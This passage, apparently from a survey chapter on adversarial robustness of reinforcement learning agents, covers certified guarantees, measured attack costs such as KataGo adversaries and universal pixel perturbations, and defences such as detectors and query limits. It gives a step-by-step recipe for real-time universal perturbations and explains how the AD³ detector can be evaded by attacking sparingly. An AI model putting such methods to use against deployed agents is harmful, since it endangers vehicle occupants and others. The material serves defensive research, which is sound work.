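Here q₁ and q₂ are the average values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If values run from 0 to 10 and the top two averages are 8 and 5, then q₁ is 0.8, q₂ is 0.5 and r is 0.42σ. More noise increases σ but also makes the actions harder to tell apart, so the best amount of noise depends on the task.

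Wu, Li and colleagues applied their certificates to nine published training methods in two Atari games, a highway simulator and cartpole. RADIAL was the most certifiable method in Freeway. In Pong, the certified limit rose and fell periodically during play, presumably as the ball approached and moved away. An agent may therefore be provably hard to deceive at some moments and easy at others, which helps an attacker who can choose when to act.

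### A guarantee for the whole episode

Kumar and colleagues avoid gaps by certifying the total reward directly. In their method, *policy smoothing*, the agent adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to its observation at every step and then chooses its action as usual. The adversary has one budget B for the whole episode: the squares of its changes to every number in every observation may sum to at most B². It may spread the budget evenly or use all of it at one critical moment.

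Suppose the return exceeds some threshold with probability p when there is noise but no attacker. Under any attack within the budget, it still exceeds the threshold with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. If B equals σ, we subtract 1 and get Φ(0.645), or about 0.74. So an agent that succeeds in 95% of noisy episodes will succeed in at least 74% of attacked ones. The table gives the guaranteed probability for other budgets.

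| Success without an attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 74% | 36% | 9% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

The formula describes an especially fragile game, in which the agent wins exactly when one number in its first noisy observation stays below a cut-off. If the agent wins 95% of the time, the cut-off is 1.645σ above the number's average. An adversary who adds σ to the number reduces that margin to 0.645σ, and the agent then wins 74% of the time. Kumar and colleagues prove that an attack of this size can't lower the win rate further for any other game or policy with the same p.

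For a single image, this follows from earlier work on classifiers. The program adds noise once, and an attack shifts the whole bell curve without changing its shape. An agent's adversary, however, can react to what has already happened. It might attack at the second step only if the noise at the first step has led the agent into a bad position. Its second perturbation then depends on the first noise, so the episode's observations together no longer follow a shifted bell curve, and the proof for images fails.

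Kumar and colleagues repair the proof in two stages. They first show that for every adversary that chooses randomly, some adversary with a fixed rule does at least as much harm. They then show that no fixed rule, even one that reacts to earlier steps, can push the success probability below the level reached in the fragile game, where the adversary uses its whole budget on one number in the first observation. That attack is again a plain shift, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, gives the formula.

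### Small budgets and short games

The formula uses an estimate of p from many noisy episodes run without an attack. The method does not require the policy's weights or a model of the environment. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each task and calculated floors that hold with 95% confidence. When the return can take many values, they apply the formula at every threshold and combine the results into a floor on the average.

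Sampling limits what the certificate can guarantee. If an agent succeeded in all 10,000 episodes, the 3/n rule would put its success rate above 99.97%. With B equal to σ, the formula then guarantees success in 99.25% of attacked episodes, which allows about one failure in 130. The guarantee covers every attack within the budget, including untried ones, but only in the environment where the episodes took place.

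Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed agents on four tasks: cartpole, Pong, Freeway, and Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In cartpole and Pong, the average score guaranteed for smoothed agents was higher than the score of undefended agents under an actual attack. The smoothed agents also did much better against the researchers' attack than the certificates guaranteed. The researchers could not tell whether the bound was too conservative for these games or the attack was too weak.

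The Pong result applies to a version that ends after the first point, typically about 100 steps. For a full game, Kumar and colleagues report that the certificates do not scale with the length of the game. This is probably because the proof has to cover games in which one small change at the start decides the outcome. In real Pong, an adversary has to win each point separately, but the formula does not account for this.

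Small changes to images also use up the budget quickly. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing all 7,056 pixels of a frame by one grey level uses a Euclidean budget of about 0.33, and doing so in 100 frames uses 3.3. For σ to equal a budget B of 3.3, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation more than three times the full pixel range, which would make the picture unrecognizable. The method therefore suits attacks on a few frames, such as the selectively timed ones in the left turn, much better than the attacks on every frame that most Atari studies use.

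### Searching for an unsafe state

Wu, Li and colleagues also propose a return certificate for an adversary who has the same limit at every step. Their program works out which other actions an attack could cause, traces the results of each over later steps, and takes the lowest return it finds. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, use a similar search to look for collisions. They regard attacks as rare, and argue that during one it matters whether the car crashes, not how much time it loses.

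Nobody can define a collision in terms of pixels, so their agent has two parts. One network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from an image, and another chooses an action based on those positions. The search then runs as follows:

1. It starts from a known true state and a small limit ε.
2. It bounds the positions that the first network could report for any image within ε of the true one.
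3. It bounds the values that the second network could assign to each action for any of those positions, and keeps every action that the bounds cannot rule out.
4. It simulates each remaining action and repeats the procedure from the resulting state, up to a fixed number of steps.
5. If no path reaches an unsafe state, it certifies ε and tries a larger limit. Otherwise it returns the last limit that it certified.

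If an attack could cause either of two actions at every step, there would be 32,768 paths over 15 steps. The search rarely needs to follow that many, because in most states the bounds leave few possible actions. Over 15 steps, it examined less than 0.001% of the possible states in the tree. This share may be small partly because the agent is vulnerable, since the search also stops as soon as it finds a dangerous path.

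The tests used a simulated highway, a two-way road and a motorway exit. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik counted a state as unsafe if the car collided or came within one distance unit of another vehicle. They looked 5, 10 and 15 steps ahead, and trained the robust agents against changes of one to three grey levels per pixel. Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training produced a meaningful safety certificate. Agents trained with bounds on their networks' outputs did better. The most consistent of these combined RADIAL's training loss with extra training for the network that estimates positions.

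These certificates come closest to the guarantees that have been argued for, but they depend on strong assumptions. The program needs a simulator that predicts the result of every action exactly, and nothing in the environment can happen by chance. On the simulated highway, all other vehicles travelled at constant speed, so the guarantee does not cover a driver who brakes unexpectedly, even if the camera image is perfect. The search also has to start from the true state, but a car on the road knows its state only through sensor readings, which an attacker may have falsified. Engineers could still use the program before deployment to find traffic situations in which a small perturbation leads to a crash.

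### Returns that count disasters more heavily

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a floor on a measure that gives bad episodes more weight:

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)]

R is the return, E is the average over episodes, and β is a negative number that sets the degree of caution. When β is close to zero, the measure is roughly the average return minus a penalty for variance. Suppose an agent scores 10 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its average is 9.5, but with β at −0.6 the measure is only 4.9. An agent that always scores 9 gets 9 on both, so it ranks higher on the measure.

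The worst attack on this measure is hard to find directly, so Li, Panda and Xiang consider every set of episodes whose statistics differ from those of unattacked noisy episodes by no more than a calculated amount. These sets include every result an attack within the budget can cause, and probably many it cannot, so the worst case among them is a valid lower bound on the measure under attack. Finding that worst case reduces to an ordinary optimisation with two unknowns, which the program solves using sampled episodes.

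The calculation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an attack is the worst case for the probability of reaching a threshold. This suggests that the assumption is harmless here too, but Li, Panda and Xiang do not prove it for their own measure.

Floors were computed for the spacecraft task Lunar Lander with noise of 0.05, for cartpole with noise of 0.2, and for a model of machine maintenance with noise of 0.5. Agents trained with moderate caution generally had higher floors than agents trained for the average return, even when the floor was for the average return. Too much caution lowered the floors again. In Lunar Lander, the floors rose as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, and fell at −0.8. One possible explanation, from the maintenance task, is that a cautious agent repairs the machine early, so misreading the level of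 wear is less likely to change its decision.

Some of the Lunar Lander certificates are less impressive than they seem, because the budgets ran from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25 is already five times the noise. By the formula of Kumar and colleagues, an outcome with a probability of 99.9% would be guaranteed a probability of only 3% at that budget. At the larger budgets, the guaranteed minimums probably reflect little more than how badly each agent does in its worst ordinary episodes.

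### Certified robustness and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and warn that today's guarantees may be security theatre. Their paper is mainly about classifiers and mentions reinforcement learning as a newer application.

A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input that would change the decision. It does not establish that the decision is right or that the input is genuine. If an attacker has already replaced a picture, the program may certify the wrong answer with a wide margin. For an agent, this matters when the attack exceeds the assumed limit. As long as the attack stays within that limit, the true observation lies in the certified range, so the agent takes the same action it would have taken without the attack. A larger attack could remove a pedestrian from the image, and the program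 may then certify full acceleration towards that person.

This objection applies to action certificates that a program computes on the road. It is weaker against the return certificates of Kumar and colleagues, which are based on the rewards the agent earned in episodes without an attacker. A wrong decision that reduces reward therefore lowers the certified minimum. The safety search also checks the true simulated state rather than the network's estimate of it.

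Other objections apply to every method. Cullen and colleagues note that certified limits are often so small that they exclude some changes people cannot notice. For an image of 84 by 84 pixels, a Euclidean limit of 1 allows all pixels to change equally by at most 1/84 of the brightness range, or about three grey levels. An attacker can also choose a kind of change that the certificate does not measure. Rotating or shifting the picture may exceed any practical limit while leaving the scene recognisable. The false signs and striped patterns in the physical tests are further examples, and none of the certificates covers an opponent's legal moves in Go.

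Computation also limits certificates. According to Cullen and colleagues, tracing bounds through a network takes so much time and memory that it is infeasible for complex models or high-dimensional data. Smoothing works with almost any network, but it needs many samples, though these can run in parallel. Computing an action certificate for every decision would require running the agent's network many times per step. A return certificate requires thousands of episodes, but designers can compute it once, before deployment.

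Cullen and colleagues also think certificates could do harm. An attacker who can read them learns where not to look for a successful attack, so the researchers recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Operators who believe that a guarantee is enough may neglect other protection.

The position paper considers two possible defenses of certificates. The first is that an incomplete improvement is still an improvement. The second is that researchers currently write for technical readers, who can be expected to understand the limits, and that wider use can wait for later work. Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection has value, but argue that the word "guarantee" encourages complacency, especially once certificates reach people who do not know the details.

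The history of defences gives researchers who develop certificates a stronger argument. Wu, Li and colleagues want to end the cycle in which a new attack breaks each new defence, as happened with published classifier defences and with KataGo. A valid certificate does end the cycle for the attacks it covers, because no later discovery can overturn it. A good score against today's attacks may last only until someone designs a better attack.

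The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what people will infer from it. Cullen and colleagues propose treating a certificate as one part of risk management, alongside monitoring and human checks. They also want researchers to explain what a certified distance means for a particular use, because a distance of 2 may be large for one dataset and trivial for another. For a car, that means comparing the certified distance with its sensors' errors and with the changes an attacker could realistically cause.

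## Measured attack costs and what they imply for defence

How far an attacker will realistically go depends on the resources the attack requires. Researchers have measured some of these, mainly computing time, and the figures can help designers decide which defences are worthwhile.

### What an attacker pays for

No single number describes an attack's cost, because an attack can be cheap in one respect and expensive in another.

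| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacked steps | Two or three of up to 30 in the left turn |
| Perturbation size | A change of 0.01 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Queries | Running KataGo's network billions of times in practice games |
| Computation in advance | Seconds for an Atari agent, thousands of processor-days for KataGo |
| Computation per step | 0.027 milliseconds to alter what an Atari agent observes |
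| Access | A copy of the victim's weights, or the ability to change its memory |
| Equipment | A printed sign or a projector |
| Risk of detection | An automatic alarm, a suspicious passenger or an arrest |

Some of these costs arise once, during preparation, and others arise with each attack. If preparation costs F and each attack costs a further v, the average cost per attack over N attacks is F/N + v.

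Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to prepare and works against 10,000 identical vehicles, which is $1 per vehicle. If the fleet ran 100 different networks and the attacker had to prepare separately for each, preparation would cost $100 per vehicle. But the manufacturer would have to test 100 networks instead of one, and the variety would help little if an attack on one network also worked on the others. The cost of carrying out each attack may matter more than the cost of preparation. If each attack also takes $50 of equipment and travel, the total for the identical fleet is $51 per vehicle, almost none of it for computing.

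Simulators are a poor guide to the access a real attacker would have. Schott and colleagues note that perturbing an observation or an action is easy in any simulated environment, because it only changes a list of numbers, whereas perturbing the true state requires changing the environment itself. On a road, the true state may be easier to perturb, since any driver can change it by braking, but changing the numbers inside another car requires breaking into its computer first.

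### Perturbations prepared in advance

A moving car does not wait while an attacker computes a false observation, so slow attacks might seem harmless outside a simulator. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, got round this by doing nearly all the computation before the game. They looked for a *universal perturbation*, a fixed pattern of small pixel changes that an attacker can add to whatever the agent observes. Their main method works as follows:

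1. The attacker copies the victim's network and records one episode of its play.
2. From the recording, the attacker keeps the situations in which the agent's preferences between actions differ by more than average, since a wrong action is likely to matter most there.
3. The program goes through these situations in turn. Wherever the current pattern fails to change the agent's action, it finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the pattern, and trims the result to the limit ε.
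4. It repeats this until the pattern changes the action in 95% of the situations, or until it reaches a set number of passes.

For agents that play Pong, preparing the attack pattern took between 11 and 42 seconds on average, depending on the training algorithm. Adding it took 0.027 milliseconds per step. The game shows 60 frames a second, which leaves an attacker about 16 milliseconds per frame after the agent's own calculation, roughly 600 times as long as adding the pattern takes.

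Tekgul and colleagues tested three such attacks in three Atari games, using agents from three training algorithms in each game. At ε = 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, the attacks destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent playing Freeway, reducing returns by up to 100%. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect. Slow attack computation therefore doesn't protect an agent if the attacker can do the slow part in advance.

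One of the two older attacks in the comparison needed five to seven seconds of computation during a game of Pong, far too long for a real-time attack. The other, FGSM, needed only 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds per step, which is easily fast enough, but it requires the attacker to rewrite frames already in the agent's memory. This is because the agent bases each decision on the last four frames it has stored, and FGSM calculates a change to all four together. With a universal pattern, the attacker changes each frame as it arrives. Tekgul and colleagues point out that an attacker who can rewrite the memory could ruin the agent's performance without any carefully computed perturbation.

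The extra computing time spent on preparation can also lower the attacker's risk of detection. At the same ε, the main method changed the image less than FGSM did, because it searches for the smallest change that works. A cruder universal attack took only five to seven seconds to prepare for Pong, but its changes were larger.

The attacks on the simulated robots Walker2d and Humanoid were just as fast, but they needed a larger ε, about 0.2, to be effective. These attacks targeted the critic, as did the weak attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on Walker2d. Tekgul and colleagues expect that attacking the policy directly would be more efficient, so the robots are probably easier to fool than these figures suggest.

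All these attacks require the victim's weights and a way to alter every frame before it reaches the network. The measured 0.027 milliseconds does not include the work needed to gain that access to the frames.

### The price of beating KataGo

Wang and colleagues measured in GPU-days how much training their Go adversaries needed. A GPU-day is one day's work by a V100, a data-centre processor. They estimated that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 GPU-days. The table compares this figure with those for the passing attack and for three stages in the training of the ring attack.

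| Attack | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, KataGo without search | 20.4 | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| Ring, KataGo at 4,096 visits | 749.6 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| Ring, KataGo at 4,096 visits | 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 94% |
| Ring, KataGo at 4,096 visits | 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

At an assumed price of $50 per GPU-day, the passing attack cost about $1,000 and the complete ring attack about $111,000. An attacker content to win 94% of the time could have stopped the ring attack at about $60,000, since the remaining $51,000 or so raised the win rate by less than two percentage points.

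These percentages are uncertain because they depend on estimates of the compute used to train the victim. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo's training took 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the attack's share from 14% to about 10% even though the attacker used the same amount of compute.

Much of the computation in the ring attack went to KataGo's search. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because towards the end it practised against a version that used up to 131,072 visits per move, which made each game very slow. Tseng and colleagues saw the same effect when they attacked one of their own defended programs, where quadrupling the victim's visits slightly more than quadrupled the computation the attacker needed.

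Search thus deters attacks, but the defender spends the extra compute on every move of every game, while the attacker spends it only during training. The attacker may not need to train against the full amount of search the defender uses. The last adversary in the nine rounds of attack and defence trained against opponents searching with at most 512 visits, yet it remained dangerous to opponents using 65,536.

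The next table gives the amount of training used in later attacks on defended programs. The totals include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The last column gives only the additional training.

| Victim | Attack | Total GPU-days | Share of victim's total | Additional GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 3,378 | 13% | 1,155 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 1,865 | 6% | 1,697 |
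| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 7,337 | 26% | 1,005 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, fresh adversary | 1,401 | 5% | 1,237 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, continued from the original | 2,434 | 9% | 211 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 2,632 | 467% | 409 |

Attackers of the defended versions of KataGo used between just under 5% and 26% as much compute as was used to train those versions. The percentage was higher for the transformer because it had trained for only 563 GPU-days, about a quarter of what the original ring adversary had already used.

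The last column applies to an attacker who already has an earlier adversary. The attack on the May 2024 network took 293 additional GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train that network. An attacker who starts from nothing needs much more compute, so each published adversary reduces the amount needed for the next attack.

### Why finding attacks cost more than patching them

In the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues used 5,114 GPU-days to train adversaries and 282 to train KataGo to beat them, so finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as patching them. This seems to contradict the previous table, where attackers needed a small fraction of the computation used to train the victim.

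The two comparisons use different figures for the defender. The 18-fold difference counts only the patches, whereas the shares in the table count everything that went into the defended program:

| Part of the defended program's cost | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 21,681 |
| Original ring adversary | 2,223 |
| Adversaries from the first eight rounds | 4,109 |
| Nine patches | 282 |
| Total | about 28,300 |

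The patches account for 1% of the total compute. Most of the rest went into training KataGo to play Go, which a defender would need to do even without an attacker. The total excludes the adversary trained in the ninth round, because its purpose was to test the finished program. That adversary and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days, which is 26 times the compute used for the patches but only 26% of the compute used for the whole program.

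In this experiment the defenders also had to train the adversaries, since they could not patch a weakness they had not found. The 6,332 GPU-days spent on adversaries up to the eighth round therefore count towards both attack and defence. An outsider did not need that whole series, because the fresh adversary, trained for 1,401 GPU-days, still won most of its games against the defended agent at 512 visits. It nearly always lost at 4,096 visits, so the defence had at least weakened an attack that used less compute.

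Tseng and colleagues conclude that finding attacks is the bottleneck for this kind of defence. If defenders could find varied attacks more efficiently, they could train against many more of them. They might not need a complete attack each time. One suggestion is to perturb the network's internal signals during training, instead of finding a sequence of moves that produces the same failure. More efficient search methods would also help attackers, unless those methods require access that only the defender has.

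### Why measured costs are upper bounds

Tseng and colleagues define a program's robustness to training computation as the smallest amount of training that produces an adversary able to win a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so an experiment shows only that the amount of training used was enough for an attack, and another method may need far less.

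An attacker needs at most as much compute as the victim's training used to win half the games, because repeating that training produces an equally strong program. An attacker who has the victim's weights can play with a copy and win half the games without any training. A useful comparison of attacks therefore has to state what access the attacker has.

In several of the Go experiments, the measured compute was more than the attack needed. The ring adversary trained against the December 2023 network took 1,098 additional GPU-days and won 27% of its games against that network at 65,536 visits. The adversary built for the May 2024 network took only 293 and won 35% against the December network, which it had never trained against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary that used more compute had settled early on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. They also estimate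 that a better training schedule would have saved about 420 of the 1,195 GPU-days in the fourth round.

Some attacks need no training. Wang and colleagues wrote a few simple strategies by hand for comparison, and one, playing White, won almost half its games against a version of KataGo without the passing rule. After Pelrine worked out how to play the ring attack himself, people could use it with almost no effort.

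Published figures can also understate the cost of discovering an attack, because they usually cover only the successful run and leave out salaries and abandoned experiments. Tseng and colleagues mention one attempt that started the adversary from KataGo's own network and made no progress over 50 million training steps. The original ring adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, and an attacker with a smaller budget might have given up just before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

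An attack that succeeds with little money or compute is strong evidence that a defence is weak, but a defence that has only been broken with a lot of either may still be weak, because a less demanding attack could exist. Certificates give a lower bound by ruling out successful attacks below a stated size. However, they measure size as a distance between observations, and nobody knows how to convert that distance into dollars or GPU-days.

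### Patches and fixed rules

KataGo's history suggests that patching a known attack takes few resources and works, but does not last. After the developer added examples of the latest attacks in February 2024, the ring adversary's success at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's success at 512 visits fell from 91% to no wins in 200 games. Producing a ring adversary that again won most of its games then took the 293 GPU-days described above.

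Patching may still be worthwhile because it forces the attacker to use more computation on a new attack. Wang and colleagues found that each percentage point of attack success took more computation against the patched KataGo than against the original. They consider it plausible that far more training of this kind would make attacks require too much computation to be practical. In the nine rounds, each patch took between 8 and 85 GPU-days and each new attack between 238 and 1,195. A defender who could respond to every attack as soon as it appeared would use much less computation than the attacker.

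This supports defences that keep learning after release, which Tseng and colleagues suggest as an alternative to a fixed program. But someone has to notice an attack before the defence can adapt to it. A Go program's developer can learn about an attack from a lost game, whereas a car manufacturer might learn about one from a crash. Each update to the car's software would also need safety tests before it reached the road, and evidence collected with the old version would no longer fully apply.

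Even a simple rule can introduce a new weakness, as KataGo's passing rule did. In some positions, known as *seki*, whichever player first moves next to the other's stones loses a group. Passing is often the right move, but the rule can force KataGo to play and lose its stones. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that repeatedly set up such positions. It beat KataGo when the rule was on and lost when it was off.

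A driving rule such as "brake if the distance ahead is too short" would need the same scrutiny. The rule blocks attacks that make the car accelerate into something, but it gives an attacker who can fake an obstacle a reliable way to make the car brake. That trade-off is probably good at a junction and worse on a fast road with traffic close behind.

### Protecting the moments that matter

An attacker who can choose when to strike will target the steps where the agent is weakest, so the agent's average resistance is a poor measure of its security. Suppose an agent withstands false observations at 27 of the 30 steps in a turn, but not at the three where it decides whether to pull out. It withstands them 90% of the time, but the attacker will strike at the other three steps. Further training that makes the agent steadier at the 27 easy steps would improve its average score but leave it just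 as vulnerable to this attacker. The designers would do better to concentrate on the three weak steps, for instance by adding a second sensor or more training examples of that decision.

Defenders who protect an agent only at critical moments need to know which moments are critical. If they rely on the agent's own estimates, they may miss the dangerous ones, just as KataGo failed to detect the threat to its rings. A ring also takes dozens of moves to build, so there may be no short critical period to protect. If the usual critical steps are well defended, an attacker may use earlier ones to steer the agent into a situation that nobody had marked as critical.

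A certificate for a whole episode accounts better for the attacker's choice of when to act, because it covers every way of distributing a limited total change across the steps. Suppose an attacker can change the observation by a Euclidean distance of at most ε at any one step. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attack on k steps uses at most ε√k. This is 1.73ε for three steps and 5.48ε for 30. A certificate with a budget of 2ε therefore covers every attack on up to four steps, wherever in the episode they fall. It does not cover full-sized changes at 30 steps, but it would cover changes of about 0.37ε at each.

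The certificate's guarantee within that budget depends on how much noise the agent can tolerate, as it does in policy smoothing. The illustration also assumes that ε limits the change to the observation as a whole. If ε instead limits each of the 26 readings in the left turn separately, changing all of them by ε uses 5.1ε in a single step, and the same certificate doesn't cover even one fully attacked step.

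### Keeping the network secret

Tekgul and colleagues' attacks require a copy of the victim's network, so keeping the weights secret would block them in their present form. Tekgul and colleagues consider existing black-box methods too slow for a real-time attack because they have to query the agent repeatedly. They propose to query the agent in advance, train an imitation of it on the responses, compute a universal pattern for the imitation, and use that pattern on the real agent. They leave this for future work, so they did not measure how well the pattern would transfer.

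Keeping a Go program's network secret gave partial protection against adversarial programs but hardly any against people. The ring adversary only occasionally beat superhuman programs it had not trained on, which might be enough for an attacker who needs a single win but not for one who needs to win reliably. Human players, however, successfully used the same idea against several programs without querying their networks.

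The recordings used against safe-driving agents also suggest that secrecy offers limited protection, since recordings of one agent were about as useful for attacking another agent as for attacking the one recorded. A weakness is likely to stay secret longest if it is specific to one network, such as an exact pattern of pixel changes. Secrecy offers less protection when similar training produces the same mistake in many networks, particularly if people can describe the mistake in a sentence.

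A manufacturer can keep its weights off the internet, but the cars it sells or operates contain them. Someone who buys a car can study its computer for months. Hardware protection makes that study more expensive, but under the earlier cost formula the attacker bears this expense once for all identical vehicles.

### Limits on queries

Limiting how often outsiders can run the network works best against attacks that need many queries, such as those on Go. The ring adversary played about a million training games with 600 visits per move, and according to Tseng and colleagues, roughly half of such visits run the victim's network. If we assume 100 adversary moves per game, that makes about 30 billion queries, not counting the ones KataGo used to choose its own moves. At 1,000 queries a second, a server would take almost a year to answer them.

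A query limit is useless if the attacker can run a private copy of the agent, as anyone can with KataGo. It also does little against an attacker who prepares on a similar open program and queries the target only a few times at the end. For a company that offers its agent only through a server, the limit is still a simple way to make the most thorough attacks slow and easy to detect.

### Alarms and their price

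A detector can make an attack harder even if the agent remains fragile. AD³, a detector by Tekgul and colleagues, monitors the agent's actions rather than the picture. It first records how often each action follows another in a safe environment. During a game, it compares the current sequence with that record and raises an alarm if the two differ too much for too long. In Pong, it detected all five attacks tested, with no false alarms. In Freeway, it achieved perfect results for 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack, but missed half of the attacked games in one of the others. It did worse in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had recorded enough actions.

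The problem seen in Breakout would be more serious at a junction. In Pong, the AD³ detector ignores the first 400 steps because the statistics are still unstable, then judges the agent's behaviour over periods of 200 steps. A left turn lasts at most 30 steps, and an attack on it needs two or three. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could evade the detector by attacking less often or only at selected moments. They argue that this also reduces the damage, which is true of attacks that depend on constant interference but not of the attack on the left turn.

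Detection and certificates could therefore complement each other. A certificate with a total budget is most useful against attacks on a few steps, while a statistical detector needs many attacked steps to work. If the certificate forces the attacker to spread larger changes over more of the episode, the detector has more evidence to use. Some attacks in between may still escape both. Schott and colleagues caution that adding layers of defence does not by itself improve robustness, so designers would have to test the combination against an attacker who knows about both.

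Another defence, Visual Foresight, shows why that test matters, because testing it only against FGSM would have suggested that it solved the problem. It predicts each new frame from earlier ones and uses the prediction to choose an action when the real frame seems altered. Against FGSM at a limit of 0.01, it restored the Pong agent's perfect score of 21. But the universal patterns of Tekgul and colleagues reduced the defended agent's score to about 0.5 with one method and to −21, the worst possible, with another.

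A detector's value also depends on what the agent can do after an alarm. In their Pong experiment, Tekgul and colleagues counted a game as not lost if AD³ raised the alarm before the game ended, because the agent could then suspend play. Schott and colleagues likewise recommend detection for settings where the agent does not have to act on every observation. A car halfway across a junction can't pause. It has to brake, continue or rely on another sensor, and any of these could be wrong.

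Attack detectors can also disrupt ordinary trips with false alarms. Suppose attackers target one trip in ten million, and a detector raises a false alarm on one trip in ten thousand. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack. That may be acceptable if each one only slows the car for a few seconds. If each one stops the car in traffic, the detector could cause more accidents than it prevents, and an attacker who learned how to trigger it could stop cars without fooling the driving policy.
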